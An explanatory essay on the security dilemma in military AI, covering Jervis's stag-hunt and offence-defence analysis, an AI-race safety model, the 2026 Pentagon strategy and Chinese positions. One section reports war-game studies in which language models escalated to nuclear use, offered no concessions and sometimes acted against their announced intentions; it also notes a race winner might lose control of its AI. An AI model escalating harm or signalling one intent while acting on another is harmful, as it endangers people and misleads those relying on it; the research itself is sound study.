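# The security dilemma in military AI, and why civilian regulation and liability may not reach it

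## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. A government that buys weapons only for protection may then face better-armed neighbours, having spent money and perhaps become no safer. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why states that do not want war still arm against each other and sometimes fight, and many now apply it to the artificial intelligence that the United States, China and other powers are building into their armed forces. The narrower term "arms race" means abnormally fast military growth by two or more rivals, driven by competition between them (some researchers set a numerical threshold for the growth). States in a security dilemma do not necessarily race, and a race can also be driven by greed alone, with no security dilemma involved.

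Military AI is AI that armed forces develop, buy or use. Much of it does routine work, such as predicting when an aircraft engine will fail, scheduling supplies, translating intercepted messages or sorting satellite images. Other systems help staff officers plan operations, search enemy computer networks for weak points, or recommend targets for a human to approve. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Much of the underlying technology is dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, a language model that summarises contracts for a law firm can also summarise intelligence reports.

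The political scientist John Herz gave the dilemma its name. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) traced it to anarchy, which here means only that the groups have no common authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". Herz thought this was as true of individuals and tribes as of states, and he regarded the atomic stand-off of his day as an extreme case of a very old problem. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but put more stress on what each side cannot see. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that its rival knows this too. Because it cannot feel the rival's fear of it, it mistakes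 the rival's precautions for malice.

The standard definition comes from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which says that much of what a state can do to protect itself makes other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without endangering anyone else, but states have fewer options of that sort. Britain lived by trade and needed a navy that could keep the sea lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off other countries' trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that it could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet threatened Britain, but adds that German trade and colonies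 had long been vulnerable to the British fleet.

### Restraint or racing: a worked example

Jervis borrows from Rousseau the story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but it makes sense for him to stay only if he expects the others to stay too.

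Now put two rival states in that position. Each can show restraint, say by holding back an AI targeting system until it has passed full tests, or it can race and field the system as soon as it runs. Each values the outcomes like this:

- 4 if both show restraint
- 3 if it races alone
- 2 if both race
- 1 if it alone shows restraint

The payoffs are ranked as in the stag hunt, but their exact sizes are assumed for the arithmetic. Suppose a government thinks that its rival will show restraint with probability *p*. Its own restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. A government that puts the probability at 45% will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would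 get from mutual restraint.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. If lone restraint is worth 0 instead of 1, restraint is worth 4*p* and is the better choice only when *p* exceeds two thirds. If lone restraint is worth −2, the condition becomes 6*p* − 2 > 2 + *p*, so the government needs to be more than four fifths sure that its rival will show restraint. In general, if lone restraint is worth *s*, the threshold is (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*), which approaches 1 as *s* falls. The threshold rises even if the rival is no more hostile.

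Jervis treats the fear of exploitation as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could absorb a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, and its calm makes it less alarming in turn, but a state that expects a single surprise to destroy it cannot wait. Disputes about military AI are often similar disagreements about how much a country would lose by coming second.

The threshold can also fall. If mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4, a government needs to be only slightly more than one third sure. Inspection can give each side grounds to raise its estimate of *p*. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at each step and loses little if the other cheats.

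This analysis assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a lead. If racing alone is instead worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is worth one point more however trustworthy the rival seems. Cooperation can still emerge if the same two states play repeatedly, but not in a single round.

Governments do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railway-building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building the railway. He never mentioned the possibility of neither building.

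### Attack, defence and the four worlds

The dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, and Jervis explains the difference with two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Part of this balance is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival puts into forces that could attack. Suppose, for illustration, that it must spend 50 cents. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival answers with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking. If it must spend $1.20 instead, the same $100 million leads to $120 million, then $144 million, and the increases keep growing. When defence is cheaper than attack, states with reasonable ideas of how much safety they need can probably avoid an arms race.

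The balance also affects timing. If striking first with the forces already in hand gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted, because the side that waits is attacked first. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, describes how past research connects an offensive advantage with war. The advantage tempts states that want to take territory, and other states may attack out of fear. The historical evidence is contested, though. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, cites a 1995 paper in which the political scientist James Fearon argued that the frequency of war over broad historical periods runs counter to the theory's predictions.

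The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts and fixed guns are clearly defensive because they cannot cross a border. Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Many other weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles are built to defend against incoming aircraft, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga concluded that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belong in one category or the other even if the exact boundary is unclear, and Jervis mostly agrees with him. When observers can make the distinction, peaceful states can recognise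 one another, aggressors reveal themselves by the weapons they buy, and a ban on weapons useful for attack is an obvious treaty for governments to sign.

Putting the two variables together gives four "worlds".

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | First world: doubly dangerous | Second world: a security dilemma, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
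| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Third world: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Fourth world: doubly stable |

In the first world, states that only want to keep what they have must buy the same arms as aggressors, and they have reason to strike first. Jervis finds the second world closest to most of history. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that guard a frontier can also cross it, so neighbours stay wary but need not match every purchase. In the third world, a peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, though it still has to watch its neighbours closely and may strike first if the offensive advantage is large enough. In the fourth, a state that wants only safety has no reason to buy offensive forces. Nuclear weapons do not fit neatly into the table, because a secure second strike (forces able to survive an attack and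 retaliate) deters attackers but does not physically keep them out.

Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that they lived in something like the first world, where quick offensives decide wars, but trenches and machine guns belonged to the fourth. Jervis argues that if decision-makers had understood the weapons they already had, even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure by defence. So the severity of a security dilemma depends on what leaders believe about a technology, and they can be badly wrong until a war tests the belief. That is a reason to be careful with confident claims about whether AI favours the attacker.

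### Spirals and deterrence

Some rivals are not motivated by fear. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, rivals who mainly want safety frighten each other into conflict, so reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, the rival wants gains and only strength will stop it, so restraint invites attack. A sensible policy under one model can therefore be disastrous under the other.

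Spirals get worse when governments fail to see how their actions look to each other. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and he added the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. Two governments that think this way about each other can become enemies even if neither wants anything the other has. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom concessions would satisfy, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War.

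The security dilemma matters most to the spiral model. Slantchev (2005), in the lecture notes *The Security Dilemma*, concludes that reassuring a potential opponent could be just as important as deterring one. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies this choice to China and Russia. If they are "greedy", meaning that they want to expand for reasons other than safety, the standard advice to Washington is to strengthen its military advantages and communicate its resolve. If they are insecure, the same steps may make matters worse. A greedy state may also be insecure. The political scientist Randall Schweller argues that there is no real security dilemma once a greedy state is present. Glaser disagrees, but he accepts that greed on one side changes the game for both. A state that wants only safety may start to see expansion as useful when its neighbour is greedy, and its preferences then shift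 from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma.

Governments often assume the worst about other states' motives because motives are hard to observe. Glaser considers this bad reasoning. If a frightened state and a greedy one would both have bought the same weapons, the purchase gives an observer no reason to change its estimate of the buyer's motives.

He also finds a gap in the usual account of how arming backfires. A rival's response leaves the state that began the build-up less safe than it was just after building, but not necessarily less safe than before it started. Arming can therefore be rational even when a response is certain. In the worked example, a government that thinks its rival only 30% likely to hold back expects 1.9 from restraint and 2.3 from racing, so racing is rational given those beliefs. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) builds a general test on this point.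 If a state's circumstances call for a build-up, arming is its best policy, even counting the war that might follow. If they do not, arming reduces the state's own security and makes war needlessly likely. On this view, whether two militaries that rush to adopt AI have made a mistake depends on what dangers each faced and what else it could have done.

### What civilian controls do

Civilian law restrains risky technology in two main ways. Regulation works beforehand, by requiring a developer to test a product, document it or obtain approval before selling it, or by banning some uses. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, works afterwards, although the prospect of a lawsuit also gives firms a reason to be careful earlier. Many laws contain a defence exemption, which excludes military, defence or national security uses, and special rules can also block claims against a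 state or its suppliers. These gaps matter more if competition weakens caution. In the example above, racing meant skipping tests, and the worse a government thinks it would be to fall behind, the surer it must be that its rival will wait for test results before it will wait for its own. A firm that skipped the same tests on a product for hospitals might have to answer to a regulator or a court. If the law exempts the military version, that outside pressure is missing where the temptation to hurry may be greatest. Armed forces have their own reasons for care, since a targeting system that fails can kill the soldiers who rely on it, and they run their own tests and legal reviews. But the institutions that run these checks also feel the pressure to keep up.

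## The view that military AI traps rivals in a security dilemma

On one view, the great powers may all become less safe by building military AI, even if none of them wants a war, because each feels pressure to keep up with the others. Meserole (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*. In Meserole's account, new weapons worsen the security dilemma because rivals are unsure how the other side will use them and how powerful they will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how they would work in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. AI creates both kinds of uncertainty, and either gives strategists reason to worry. Because AI is going into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, a rival might find a surprising use for ordinary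 AI. A rival might also build much better AI and gain a lead that nobody could close.

Later writers have described in more detail how this worry could trap rivals. A state cannot count its rival's software or tell whether it is meant for defense or attack. Each side may have to match the other's speed, and may skip tests for fear of coming second.

### Capabilities that nobody can count

Before the First World War, Britain could count the battleships in Germany's yards. A satellite can count drones today, but it cannot show how well their software recognises targets, and an update can change that overnight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each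 may go to war expecting to win. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems.

This can lead even a calm government to race, because it only has to give the worst case some weight. In the stag-hunt example, a government that valued lone restraint at 1 had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would also show restraint. Suppose it now sees an even chance that the rival has hidden software good enough to make lone restraint worth −2. Lone restraint is then worth −0.5 on average, and the government has to be more than 2.5/3.5, or about 71%, sure of its rival's restraint.

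The uncertainty could also shrink. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that software may make relative strength harder to judge, but that AI used to collect and analyse intelligence could make military power much easier to see. Meserole adds that commercial markets reveal a good deal about the state of the technology, and that public demonstrations, such as a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones, also help.

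Rendall and colleagues are mostly concerned with more powerful systems than armies have now. Artificial general intelligence would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one state might pull far ahead before others could respond. In the past, states that feared such a shift have sometimes attacked before it happened. There are reasons to doubt that AI would provoke such an attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it saw that a rival's systems were improving explosively. China and the United States could already come into conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced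 chips. They add that the winner of such a race might lose control of its own AI.

They do not think this race has clearly begun. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. They fear that American talk of a race will convince Beijing that it has to race. This is a spiral-model argument, and it fails if Beijing would have raced anyway.

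### The same model for defence and attack

Jervis's fourfold table sorts cases partly by whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, and with AI they mostly cannot. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks for engineers to repair will find similar flaws in an enemy's. Software that recognises an incoming drone can also help steer one towards a target. The technology's civilian origin removes another clue. Meserole notes that armed forces developed most earlier military technologies themselves, whereas commercial demand drives AI. A rival therefore cannot treat a new data centre as harmless just because a private company owns it.

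This puts AI in the top row of the table. Whether it belongs in the first world or the milder second one depends on the offence-defence balance, which analysts disagree about. Rendall and colleagues cite some who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. They also cite James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

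Glaser's reasoning about ambiguous weapons implies that buying dual-use AI should not by itself make a rival think worse of the buyer's motives. But the rival still faces a stronger opponent, and neither side can reassure the other by choosing clearly defensive weapons. Dual use therefore probably contributes less to starting a security dilemma than to removing one of the usual ways out of it.

### Speed and the human decision

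In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster than people, even if they decided badly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) denies that the competition is an arms race but calls the problem Work described a classic security dilemma. One side automates part of its operations to react faster. The other side's officers still approve each step and now decide too late, so it automates too. The two sides' relative speed is then the same as before, but both have less control over the use of force, and either may automate further to regain an advantage.

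Ships, bases and vehicles already use automatic defences against rockets and missiles because people could not react in time. Scharre worries that more of warfare will come to move at this speed. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for human decisions. Political leaders might then struggle to limit a war or end it. High-speed trading has similarly contributed to flash crashes in financial markets, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any such halt among themselves.

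CNAS sees a related danger in crises short of war. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and can set aside guidance that no longer fits the situation. An autonomous vessel follows its programming, so its commanders have to decide its responses in advance without knowing what it will encounter. CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI system understood such broad guidance. That claim looks dated now that language models have improved, but a model that can discuss such an order sensibly might still carry it out badly.

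The mechanism depends on speed being worth more than judgement. That is plausible for shooting down a missile, but much less so for deciding whether to attack at all, where leaders often have hours or days. Scharre thought that people and machines together made the best decisions with the technology of the time. He says competition could cause a slide out of human control, but does not claim that it has.

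### Shortened testing

Fear of being second can also shorten the time between building a system and using it. Scharre's main example is a non-AI system, the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of its 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

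So a modern military will skip most of a planned set of safety tests when it is short of time. The case does not show that rivalry causes this, because the pressure came from a budget deadline and not from a competitor's aircraft. Poison gas in the First World War is a closer example. Germany's interest in it came partly from fear of French work on gas, and CNAS thinks competition may have hastened its use. Gas increased the suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage. Such competitive pressure is usually highest just before and during a war. A government may cut corners merely because it expects its rival to do so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the effect its title describes in a stylised contest.

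AI adds to the temptation because it is hard to test properly. A machine-learning system can do well in the laboratory but fail when conditions change, so a serious trial has to cover many realistic situations, including an enemy's attempts to fool it. In 2019 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, judged that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications worked safely. The Pentagon began work on a new testing framework in 2021.

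Armed forces have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, because they want to keep their own soldiers safe, and commanders also want control over their forces. Military-specification equipment is often tougher than the commercial version, even where that makes it heavier or harder to use. Scharre accepts all this and thinks that, without competition, militaries might manage AI safety more or less satisfactorily. Such discipline is possible, since the US Navy's submarine force keeps its accident rate extremely low through rigorous procedures.

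Such safety is not the norm in the US military, though. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members, and accidents overall made up nearly 32% of deaths in the force. Commanders regard some losses in training and testing as part of preparing for war. Slow procurement does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

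Wanting reliable systems also addresses only the worry about testing. Even if targeting systems worked perfectly, a rival would still find it hard to count them or to know whether their owner planned to use them in an attack, and it would still feel pressure to react faster. Such systems might well alarm the rival more than faulty ones.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competing teams trade safety for speed. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

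Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care which team wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

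Take two teams with µ = 2. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and extra competitors usually make it more dangerous. With full enmity and no information, adding a third team lowers the safety level to two thirds and raises the risk from zero to one third.

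Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a lead of 1 or more allows it to be completely safe, which happens in a quarter of cases. But a lead of 0.25 cuts its safety level to 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Overall, the added risk in close races outweighs the safety gained when the lead is large. At low µ and low enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but neither is ever safer than having no knowledge of capabilities.

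This is hard to square with Meserole's argument that uncertainty about a rival makes the dilemma worse. The two seem to differ partly because the teams in the model are uncertain about their rivals but don't assume the worst. Each team knows the true range of possible capabilities and has no special reason to think its rival is strong. A government that fills gaps in its intelligence with worst-case guesses behaves more like a team that believes its rival is just behind it.

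The kind of information also matters, and these teams learn about each other's capability but not each other's precautions. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do, a preference that arises when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. If the firms cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to quit first. Checking whether a rival has stopped could therefore help even where publishing test scores does harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine this question for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

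The 2013 model fits a contest to build one decisive AI better than it fits ordinary military adoption. Armed forces field many systems over many years, most accidents would be local, and a force that comes second with one product can recover with the next. The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from, for example, a new targeting system. The model is useful for showing how incentives can lead teams to produce an unsafe result even when they would all prefer a safe one.

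### Language models as crisis leaders

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, also put language models in charge of invented nations in war games. According to the summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most models escalated and some fell into arms-race dynamics, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models tested are now several generations old. In another early test, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

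In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident.

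At least one side used nuclear alerts, posturing or threats in every game. Claude crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Across 268 nuclear moves, the opponent de-escalated just 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

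Deadlines drastically changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It crossed the battlefield nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Some games also produced spirals of the kind Jervis described. In one, Claude mentioned "a classic security dilemma spiral" in its written reasoning and chose to de-escalate. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, arguing that backing down would invite pressure from every rival.

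These results come from a small number of games. Payne wrote the deadlines into certain scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the story's. The models received Cold War-style roles, including a leader with a taste for risk, and every game produced a winner. Payne ran all the games in English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

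Jensen and colleagues have since run a much larger test, but its design was different, so it is not a replication. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many variants, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it chose no escalation in 58%.

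Payne's much higher figures do not necessarily conflict with these, because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 16 turns (about the average length of Payne's games), it would use one in 56% of games. An opponent that keeps escalating may also prompt behaviour that a single question does not.

Inconsistency may be the bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such advice. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option.

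A real staff would use these systems differently than the games do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to draft an assessment or a list of options than to give an order. Officers can question the draft, wait for better intelligence or call the other side. The games can show that a model leaves concessions off the list, or gives different advice when asked the same question twice, but they can't show whether a staff would notice. They also don't test whether adopting AI makes rivals less secure, because the games start in a crisis.

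The clearest lesson from these games is that testing a model in only one kind of scenario can mislead. An evaluator who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would probably have judged it too passive. The opposite behaviour appeared in a second set of scenarios, which had deadlines, and a programme that is short of time may never run a second set.

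## The view that the race is real and must be won

Many people who accept that military AI is a race conclude that the United States should speed up. They worry more about losing than about racing, because they think China wants more than safety and would exploit American restraint. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's statement of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

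### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this view policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

Hegseth starts with seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a term Hegseth does not explain. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access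 to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The deadlines are short:

| Time allowed | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Offices that refuse the Chief Digital and AI Office a data request must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Every service, command and agency names at least three more projects to speed up and hands over its data catalogues |
| 60 days | Every component submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
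| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| Six months | The seven projects give their first demonstrations |
| 30 days after any public release | Forces have the newest commercial models |

Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend). He tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and hiring, though it is unclear whether he wants quicker tests or fewer of them.

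He calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" but never argues that it is one. The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in an instruction to buy systems with replaceable parts. He says that the pace of America's private sector is fuelling the race and that the United States already leads. His claim that there is a race is hard to check because the memorandum names no rival country, gives no estimate of how fast anyone else is moving, and doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* sets the goal of being the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

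### What US intelligence agencies think China wants

Hegseth does not name a rival, but in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the most capable competitor in AI and judges that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The agencies think China also wants to dominate its region, reduce the American military presence nearby and eventually unify with Taiwan. They report that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars and that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage.

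The 2030 date comes from a plan that China's government published in 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan covers industry and science as well as defence, so on its own it is weak evidence of a bid for military supremacy.

Parts of the same assessment fit the spiral model better. The agencies say that Beijing is deeply suspicious of Washington and has long believed that the United States is trying to contain China and undermine Communist Party rule. They say that America's lead in AI is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". They also say that improvements meant to make American satellites safer "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and will probably prompt new weapons. They want careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy in AI applications before armed forces deploy them broadly,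 which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ranking of the risks.

Some hawks think the agencies are too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accuses them of underestimating the country's adversaries, and especially China's strategy on Taiwan.

### The argument for racing

The case for racing rests on four premises:

- China has aims beyond its own safety.
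- Nobody can verify that China is holding back.
- A lead in military AI could decide a war, or at least deter one.
- Delay would cost lives in a war over Taiwan.

This is the deterrence model applied to AI.

The evidence for China's wider aims is strongest on Taiwan, where Beijing openly wants to change the status quo and refuses to rule out force. Verification is difficult because software is hard to count, especially when some of it is secret. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that China runs models it has not released, so the gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

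The value of a lead is easiest to see in cyber operations. During a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, the US Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems, then withdrew the immediate deadline. One of those products, Mythos, finds weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency has been testing it on American military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which cites the New York Times, a recently departed senior US official compared stopping Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament". The comparison is partly fair, because the model helps with both defence and attack. But the official was talking about a ban that Washington would impose on itself while its rivals gave up nothing, so the comparison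 is not an argument against a mutual limit.

It is less clear whether a lead in models would be decisive. Hindustan Times reports estimates that China is about six months behind or less. The Cipher Brief describes a lead of that size as almost meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. In the same article, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whichever side deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems. His argument supports Hegseth's emphasis on adoption and weakens the idea that whoever trains the best model wins.

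Hegseth's memorandum does not mention Taiwan, so the premise about it has to be inferred. The reasoning would be that American forces with slower or poorer systems would lose more people in a war over Taiwan, or fail to deter one. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, have no fixed timetable and know that a landing would carry a high risk of failure. That leaves more time for testing than a wartime footing implies. Supporters of speed can answer that a force which needs years to absorb AI has to start well before any war, although early fielding saves lives only if the systems work.

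The premises about China's aims and about the value of a lead reinforce each other. In the stag-hunt example, a government that valued lone restraint at −2 had to be more than 80% sure that its rival would hold back. If it sees a 25% chance that the rival is greedy and will race whatever happens, it can be at most 75% sure of restraint, even if a frightened rival would certainly hold back, so it races. If it valued lone restraint at 1, the threshold would be 50% and it would hold back. Supporters of racing therefore don't need to prove that China is aggressive if coming second would be terrible, because a one-in-four chance is enough.

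### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials also treat military AI as something no major power can avoid, but they describe their own part as defensive. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divide modern warfare into mechanised, "informatised" and "intelligentised" stages. Informatised war depends on networked sensors and computers. In intelligentised war, AI does much of the work of sensing, planning and controlling uncrewed weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised war as approaching, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces would develop mechanised, informatised and intelligentised capabilities together. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University (2026).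 He added that China gives priority to preventing risks.

Chinese official texts portray the United States as the country seeking supremacy. In its November 2025 arms-control white paper, China says it "will never seek hegemony or expansion" (Asia News Network, *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*, 2025). Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets the paper as an attempt to shape the rules for AI and other new fields while objecting more forcefully to American conduct.

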